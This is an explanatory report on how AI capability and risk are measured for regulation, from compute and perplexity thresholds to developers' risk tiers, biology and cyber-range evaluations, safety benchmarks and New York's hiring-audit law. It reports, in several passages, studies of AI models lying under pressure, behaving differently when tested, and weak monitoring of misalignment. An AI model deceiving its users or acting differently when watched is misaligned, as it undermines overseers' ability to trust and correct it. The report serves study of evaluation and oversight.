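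Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, recommend using compute as "a floor, not a ceiling", because its correlation with capability drifts as algorithms improve. A high compute count can then place a model in a stricter tier, but a model with a low count can still be placed there on other grounds. The EU's presumption works roughly this way, whereas in California and New York a low count is enough to exclude a model. The drift is therefore a stronger argument against the American laws than against the European one.

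### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes a different measure. He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers could then agree on common limits and not cross each one until they had made enough progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

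To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability *pᵢ* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms over all *n* tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

*L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ*

*Perplexity = e^L*

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40% to the four tokens that came next. The product of these probabilities is 0.04, so the loss is −(ln 0.04)/4 ≈ 0.80 and the perplexity is about 2.24. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

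OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7). Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Pachocki puts the next range of new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute. A more efficient pretraining method lowers a model's perplexity even if the number of operations stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

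Loss figures from different developers are not comparable, because each developer tests on its own text, and some text is easier to predict. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, and Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns that a change of vocabulary alone can change the result. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 200. If one model splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00, but both have a loss of 0.20 per character. A regulator could fix this part of the problem by requiring a common unit and a common secret text. Even OpenAI's own figures may not be comparable with each other, because the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for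 this.

Kaplan's main objection is harder to fix. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which has produced large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan gives for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
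|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Toh and Jain conclude much the same about compute. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

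A limit on loss could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those that reason before answering, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Taken at face value, this result implies that a limit would cut the speed of progress by about half. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. The developers in the data also faced no such limit. If they had, they would probably have put more effort into the later stages of training, so a limit might slow progress by less than half.

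Loss can also improve faster than capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while measured capability did not accelerate as much. Mowshowitz notes the opposite pattern in the earlier period, when GPT-5.2's loss was only slightly better than GPT-4's after almost three years of progress. A limit set at a particular loss could therefore correspond to very different capabilities in different years.

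### Composite benchmark scores

The capability scores in Kaplan's comparison come from finished models, so they include the effects of reinforcement learning. The simplest such score is the result of a single benchmark, but a benchmark becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the general knowledge test MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and the test can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

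The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places people and test questions on the same scale, as the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. In a simple version, the expected share of correct answers is

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))*

where *θ* is the model's capability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply results improve with capability. Take *a* = 1, an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2. A model that gets 73% on the easy benchmark has a capability of 1, and a model that gets 73% on the hard one has a capability of 3. The two models never took the same test, but their scores are comparable as long as enough other models took both benchmarks to establish how much harder the second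 one is.

This also allows Epoch to add harder benchmarks as the old ones become too easy. The links have to be strong, however. According to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and uses mostly internal benchmarks with few links to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. This also matters for Kaplan's argument, because outsiders can't check how much the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 depends on which abilities Anthropic chose to test. A different set of benchmarks could narrow that gap, though a large gap in the other direction seems unlikely.

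Unlike the Canadian impact score, the index is reflective, meaning it assumes that one general capability underlies all the results. That assumption is reasonable when models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, but it works badly for a model with an unusual profile. A model that is average at everything and one that is weak at most tasks but excellent at virology could receive the same score, although the second may be far more dangerous. A regulator would need tests of specific dangerous abilities to tell them apart.

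Kaplan would combine a capability index with measures of how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Kaplan would also have independent auditors work inside the companies. None of these could fully replace compute in a law like California's. A developer can calculate from its training plan whether a model will exceed 10²⁶ operations, but it can learn the model's index score only after the model exists, when the developer's own staff may already be using it.

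## Capability tests and the risk tiers of frontier developers

Frontier developers test their models directly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a company's network. They then assign each model to a risk tier, which determines how strictly they guard it and whether they can release it.

### From test results to tiers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 version) each specify safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Staff test a new model and compare the results with a written threshold. Many thresholds refer to uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it.

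| Threshold | Part of its wording | Words that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical and biological weapons | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly", "basic" |
| OpenAI, "Critical" cyber capability | The model can execute "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | "novel", "hardened" |
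| Google DeepMind, first level for weapons of mass destruction | Uplift from the model leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "expected", "severe" |

If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the chance has doubled, but 98 of 100 novices still fail. Anthropic's policy has no figure for deciding whether that is "significant" help. "Hardened" is just as vague, since it could describe a company that installs its updates promptly or one with security staff on duty all night.

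Senior executives make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders on release. A "High" rating calls for safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating calls for them during development too. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

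In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that prespecified tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on LessWrong, OpenAI's document also contains almost nothing about its tests. Developers have a reason to keep their choice of tests open, since a test chosen two years ago may be far too easy for today's models. But if a company can choose its tests after it has seen the model, outsiders can't check beforehand whether those tests cover the threshold.

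Numerical thresholds still require judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is much more precise than its threshold for weapons. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 each year, doubling that rate would multiply it by about 81, which is two years' progress in one.

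Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July version settles a case that the earlier wording left open. If progress without AI assistance would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year and AI brought it back up to 9, AI would be responsible for much of the progress, but the model would not cross the threshold because the overall pace had not increased. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants the threshold to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, which it concedes has been hard to define. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an older version, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

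### From a score to expected harm

Suppose a model gets 60% on a virology exam. A developer has to make several inferences before that score can justify a stricter tier.

| Inference | What could go wrong | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to an ability | Faulty questions, leaked answers, poor prompting | Checks of the test, repeated runs |
| From the ability to uplift for real people | Users misunderstand the advice, lack manual skill or could find the same help elsewhere | A few randomised trials |
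| From uplift to the likelihood and severity of harm | Few people try, other obstacles stop them, or safeguards work | Expert estimates, past incidents |
| From likelihood and severity to a tier | People disagree about how much risk is acceptable | None that could settle it, because it depends on values |

Developers have the most evidence about the first inference, but even this evidence is often poor. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. Other flaws could make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic's review of its own 2024 tests found that some had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

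Caban proposes a formula for how such losses add up when developers generate tasks automatically, simulate the users and have software judge the answers:

*V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃*

If the tasks preserve 70% of what the test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the judging 75%, the final score preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. The example shows why three fairly good stages don't guarantee a good result, but Caban presents the calculation as a heuristic, not a theorem. That caveat is necessary because evaluators can't directly measure validity as a percentage, and an error that inflates a score can cancel one that lowers it.

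The third inference has the least evidence. If a serious crime succeeds in 1% of attempts and a model raises this to 1.4%, then with five attempts a year the model would add 0.02 successful crimes a year, or one every 50 years. With 500 attempts a year, it would add two a year. The uplift is the same in both cases, and no test of the model could show how many people will try.

A developer still has to make these inferences when it calls its threshold a capability threshold. Anthropic's weapons threshold covers the help that people would get and the "serious potential for catastrophic damages", so deciding that a model has crossed it requires judging both uplift and severity.

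### Biology exams and a laboratory trial

Models can outscore experts on written tests of biology. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked expert virologists difficult practical questions in their own specialties. The experts averaged 22.1% with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models helped novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of biology tasks.

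| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core set | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the task with the most notable gap | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

Neither the difference in the main outcome (*p* = 0.759) nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant, though the result for growing cells came close (*p* = 0.059). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish.

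Only nine people completed the core set, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect on the main outcome. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the AI group. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would have had little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The results are good evidence that AI did not make most beginners competent at laboratory work, but only weak evidence that it did not help them at all.

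The format of a capability test seems to matter a great deal. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a trial in which people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. The trial was small, and participants only had to write. Someone with an excellent plan can still contaminate a sample or misread a result in the lab. A developer that relies on exams and written plans may therefore overestimate what a novice could do.

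Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than today's. Newer models may explain laboratory work better or detect a user's mistakes sooner, and users may have become better at asking for help. Developers released several new models in the months it took to run and publish the trial. Randomised trials are the best evidence available on uplift, but they will usually cover models that companies have already replaced.

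Anthropic did not wait for such trials before treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons in the model's September 2026 system card. The decision is cautious, and the Hong trial doesn't contradict it, since Opus 5.5 and the models in the trial are more than a year apart. In November, Anthropic judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

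A trial with novices couldn't settle the question about novel weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The policy suggests there may be only hundreds of such people. It also sets the baseline as a world with no AI better than the models of 2023. That world no longer exists, so evaluators have to imagine what a team could have done in it, and the answer will depend heavily on expert opinion.

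### The cyber range and the "Critical" tier

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal tests and expert assessments. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the threshold. Astra was the first model the company had placed in this tier.

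An independent test followed in December. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had passed a review and whose builders had not planted any way in. This is an important improvement over puzzle-like tests, in which a solution is known to exist.

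GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

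Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. But every run was on the same network. If a different company had closed the gaps that the model used, its success rate there could be much lower. Several other features of the test also affect what the result can support:

| Feature | Consequence for the "Critical" rating |
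|---|---|
| No planted way in | The models had to find their own, which is strong evidence of ability |
| No active defenders | Nobody could notice and stop them, so the result doesn't show that they could evade a security team |
| Extra starting access, because of a setup error | The models might have failed from the intended starting point |
| Safeguards switched off | The result measures what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do |

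A model can meet OpenAI's threshold in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help. Success on one simulated network, however frequent, can't show that a model can do this in many systems or in real-world ones. The second concerns novel strategies against hardened targets, and the result fits it better. The extra access complicates this match but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI's summary of the threshold assumes that the model has "the right tools and access".

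AISI considers the result to support the "Critical" rating, which is fair if "hardened" means well configured. If it also means closely watched, the evidence is incomplete. Estimating how likely real attacks are would require knowing more about defenders, but also considering the price. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so money would stop very few attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

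Zero Energy separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol very clearly, but it can't show which of two stronger models is more dangerous if both succeed every time. AISI would need a harder range to compare such models, and active defenders would be an obvious addition.

### METR's review of the misalignment evidence

Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is harder to test than knowledge or hacking. Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to sabotage something important, such as the training of their successors. A developer can argue that such a system couldn't do serious damage, that it wouldn't try to, or that staff would catch it if it did.

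Anthropic concluded in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In October, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

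How long a conclusion of low risk holds depends on the reason given for it. A conclusion based on good alignment training may also hold for the next model if the training still works, but one based on the models' lack of ability becomes weaker with each improvement in ability.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This objection is serious because a reassuring result is informative only if a high-risk model would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose an evaluator starts out 80% sure that the risk is low. If 95% of low-risk models and 70% of high-risk ones would get a reassuring result, that result would raise the evaluator's confidence only to 84%. If just 10% of high-risk models would get one, confidence would rise to 97%. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

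METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Other reports get an outside review only if Anthropic chooses to have one or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one.

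### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Developers also publish scores on benchmarks for qualities such as truthfulness and harmlessness. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) questioned whether these benchmarks measured anything separate from general capability. They combined many models' results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including a popular test of truthfulness, but others, such as some measures of bias and power-seeking, did not.

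In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this is a test of discriminant validity. If a truthfulness score has a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, the two share 81% of their variance, and a company could raise the score just by building a bigger model, then present the gain in capability as progress on safety. The benchmark may still be valid, because a model that knows more may make fewer false statements. But that leaves open whether the model would be honest when it had a reason not to be.

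*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), also led by Ren, tried to separate honesty from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes by asking neutral questions, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. A test that counted only correct statements would have recorded their gain in knowledge as a gain in truthfulness.

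Scores on dangerous-capability tests are expected to correlate with general capability, because a model needs knowledge and reasoning to help with virology or hacking. A virology test without that correlation would be suspicious. The test is useful for assigning risk tiers if it also identifies models that are unusually strong or weak in virology.

Public benchmarks also leave some capabilities untested. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, sorted by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No question in any of the public benchmarks covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers have private tests for some of these, but public benchmark scores alone would provide no evidence about them.

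### Ratings of the frameworks themselves

Several organisations now grade the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. The criteria come from an earlier proposal, partly by the same people, that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers gave each company between 0% and 100% on every criterion, weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, and averaged the results across four equally weighted areas.

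Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices already in use.

These ratings are also an instrument, and they raise the same questions as any other. The ranking depends partly on the decision to give governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, a quarter of the total weight. Averaging only the other three areas (risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment) changes the order:

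| Company | Published score | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 23% |

OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic, and G42, an Emirati company, falls from third place to fifth. Governance probably belongs in the score, but there is no inherent reason for it to count for a quarter. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. Even if the scoring is honest, a company advised by the people who wrote the criteria is more likely to use the language they look for.

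AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, rated the companies differently, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score explicit commitments, and that Google DeepMind's framework uses more discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The two ratings may therefore measure different things, and neither should be treated as a general measure of how safe a company is.

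A more basic limitation is that the SaferAI scores cover only what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score well for defining a threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyber capability. The final version, published a month after the model's release, no longer contained the thresholds.

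The reliability of the ratings is uncertain. One researcher made the first assessment for three of the areas and another for governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the scores until little disagreement remained. This can improve the final scores, but it doesn't show whether an independent team would have arrived at similar ones. The team published its reasoning and quotations for all 780 scores, so another team could try to reproduce them.

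The ratings also go out of date. The 34% that Stelling and colleagues reported is for version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a rewrite that has fewer fixed requirements.

### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

The developers' best argument for capability thresholds is that they are practical. A company can test what a model does before releasing it, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. A figure such as "one in a million per year" could look scientific but depend on guesses about how many people want to cause mass harm. A capability threshold also gives staff something definite to watch for, so they can prepare safeguards early.

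Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The company now argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore recommends strict standards for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet them alone. It still promises to publish its assessment of the remaining risk, including the absolute level.

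Critics reply that a capability threshold hides a decision about the probability and severity of harm the developer will accept. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that frontier developers' practices often depart from established risk management. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state the greatest risk it will accept. They argue that a company without a stated limit sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders can't easily see if that limit rises. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Stelling and colleagues also worry about comparisons with competitors, because every company could lower its standards while remaining no worse than the rest.

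A stated limit on harm would lead directly to a requirement that someone can test. In the imaginary crime from earlier, suppose a developer accepts at most 0.001 additional successful crimes a year. If five people try each year and the model would add 0.02 successes, the safeguards have to block 95% of the added harm. But if 500 people try, the safeguards have to block 99.95%, and the developer doesn't know which figure is right.

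*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests a compromise in which companies use risk estimates to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable, could connect the risk estimates to the thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adopts safety cases as a goal but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

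The compromise seems better than either alternative. A risk estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100 is too uncertain to base a release decision on. But a developer that publishes one has to state how many attackers it expects and how well it thinks its safeguards work. A police force or security agency may know enough to correct those assumptions.

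## What happens when a score carries consequences

When a score affects who gets a job or whether a company can release a model, people have a reason to seek a better score. Acting on the score can also help or harm people in ways its designers did not expect. Testing specialists disagree about whether these effects are part of validity. Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, shows what the disagreement means for a regulator.

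### The dispute over consequential validity

Messick treated the effects of using a test as evidence about its validity, but a bad effect counted against validity only if it came from a fault in the measurement, such as questions on a hiring test that are irrelevant to the job. An employer would still have to consider other bad effects when deciding whether to use the test.

In *Consequential Validity: Right Concern, Wrong Concept* (1997), the education researcher James Popham agreed that test developers and users should examine the consequences of using a test, but wanted "validity" to refer only to the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores. If a school used accurate reading scores to expel its weakest readers, Popham would blame the policy and still call the interpretation of the scores valid.

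Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a narrower definition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this definition because heat makes the liquid expand. It would be hard to show that Canada's impact score meets it, because the score is an additive index.

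Each view gives a different task to a regulator that requires employers to publish impact ratios:

| View | What the regulator would investigate |
|---|---|
| Messick | Whether the ratios support the conclusions people draw about bias, and whether publishing them affects hiring as intended |
| Popham | The same conclusions as a matter of validity, and the effects on hiring in a separate review of the policy |
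| Borsboom and colleagues | Whether the software has a real tendency to disadvantage a group, and whether that tendency causes the ratios to differ |

Popham's separation makes it easier to tell a bad measure from a bad policy, but an agency may check the measure and never examine the policy. A regulator can keep the two distinct without neglecting the policy by investigating the policy's effects, whether or not it counts them as part of validity, and reporting those findings separately from its findings on the measure.

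### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

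The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a work sample 25%, the law covers the tool. If another employer gives the same score 50% and an interview 50%, the law does not cover it, although the score counts for more.

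For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In one of the department's examples, 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 7 of 17 Native American women (41.2%) advance, which gives the women a ratio of 0.79. If one more of them had advanced, it would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but some very small groups exceed that threshold. In another of the department's examples, which has 168 applicants, a group of four makes up 2.4%, so the auditor must include its ratio.

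Many tools give scores without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of that group scoring above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

This method can miss large differences among the top candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, describe two groups whose scores both average 50, but which differ in how widely the scores are spread. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14 and the groups are equally large, the results are:

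| Cut-off score | Group A (narrow spread) above it | Group B (wide spread) above it | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 0.80 |
| 50 (the median) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20 |

The audit would report a perfect ratio of 1, but an employer that interviewed only people with scores above 60 would select members of Group B at five times the rate of Group A.

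The problem also appears in real data, though less dramatically. Filippi and colleagues obtained scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. They made 20 comparisons between results at the median and results at this cut-off, covering sex and ethnicity for each model. In three comparisons, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8 at the company's cut-off but not at the median, though one of these differences was trivial (0.786 against 0.800). In another comparison, a ratio was below 0.8 at the median but not at the company's cut-off.

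Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, but say an auditor who knows the employer's actual cut-off should use that instead. They work for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits.

### What the audit leaves out

An auditor can do everything the law requires without checking whether the tool predicts job performance. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that equal impact ratios do not show that a model evaluates qualifications accurately. The law also does not require impact ratios for age or disability.

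Employers can pool their data, so an audit may provide little information about any one of them. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely entirely on other employers' data. After that, it has to contribute its own, but the law sets no minimum share. If one employer interviews the top half of applicants and another the top 5%, a pooled ratio might not describe either employer.

Pooling different jobs can also hide disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, with no statistically significant disparity. But the impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs. The paper concludes that an audit like New York's would have missed these gaps. That is true if the audit combined all the jobs and looked only at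 final hires. However, New York's rule concerns the step at which the tool operates, so an audit of shortlisting software could have found the gaps if the auditor had separated the jobs.

Missing data on race and sex create further uncertainty. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how much the ratios could change if every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to a particular group. If *s* of the group's *n* known applicants advanced and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

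*s / (n + x)* and *(s + x) / (n + x)*

In the city's example, 170 of 390 Black applicants advanced, for a ratio of 0.84, and 250 people were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be between 0.51, if none of them advanced, and 1.27, if all of them did. These extremes are unlikely. But if Black people made up the same share of the unknown applicants as of the known ones, about 38 of the 250 would be Black, and the ratio would fall to 0.77 if none of them advanced.

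### The compliance studies

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. Each student spent up to 30 minutes on an employer, as a determined jobseeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit report.

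These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have used it in ways the law does not cover. An employer could also have emailed its notice, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

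Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits, each of which contains many ratios. At a rate of nine low ratios in 386, an audit with 20 independent ratios would have about a 38% chance of including at least one. All the low ratios in the larger collection involved race, or race and sex together, rather than sex alone.

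Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, also found serious problems with the audits' quality. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. More than half had at least one ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the rule compares every group with the highest one. Some audits used randomly generated scores for invented applicants. One auditor marked tools as "passed" on various standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

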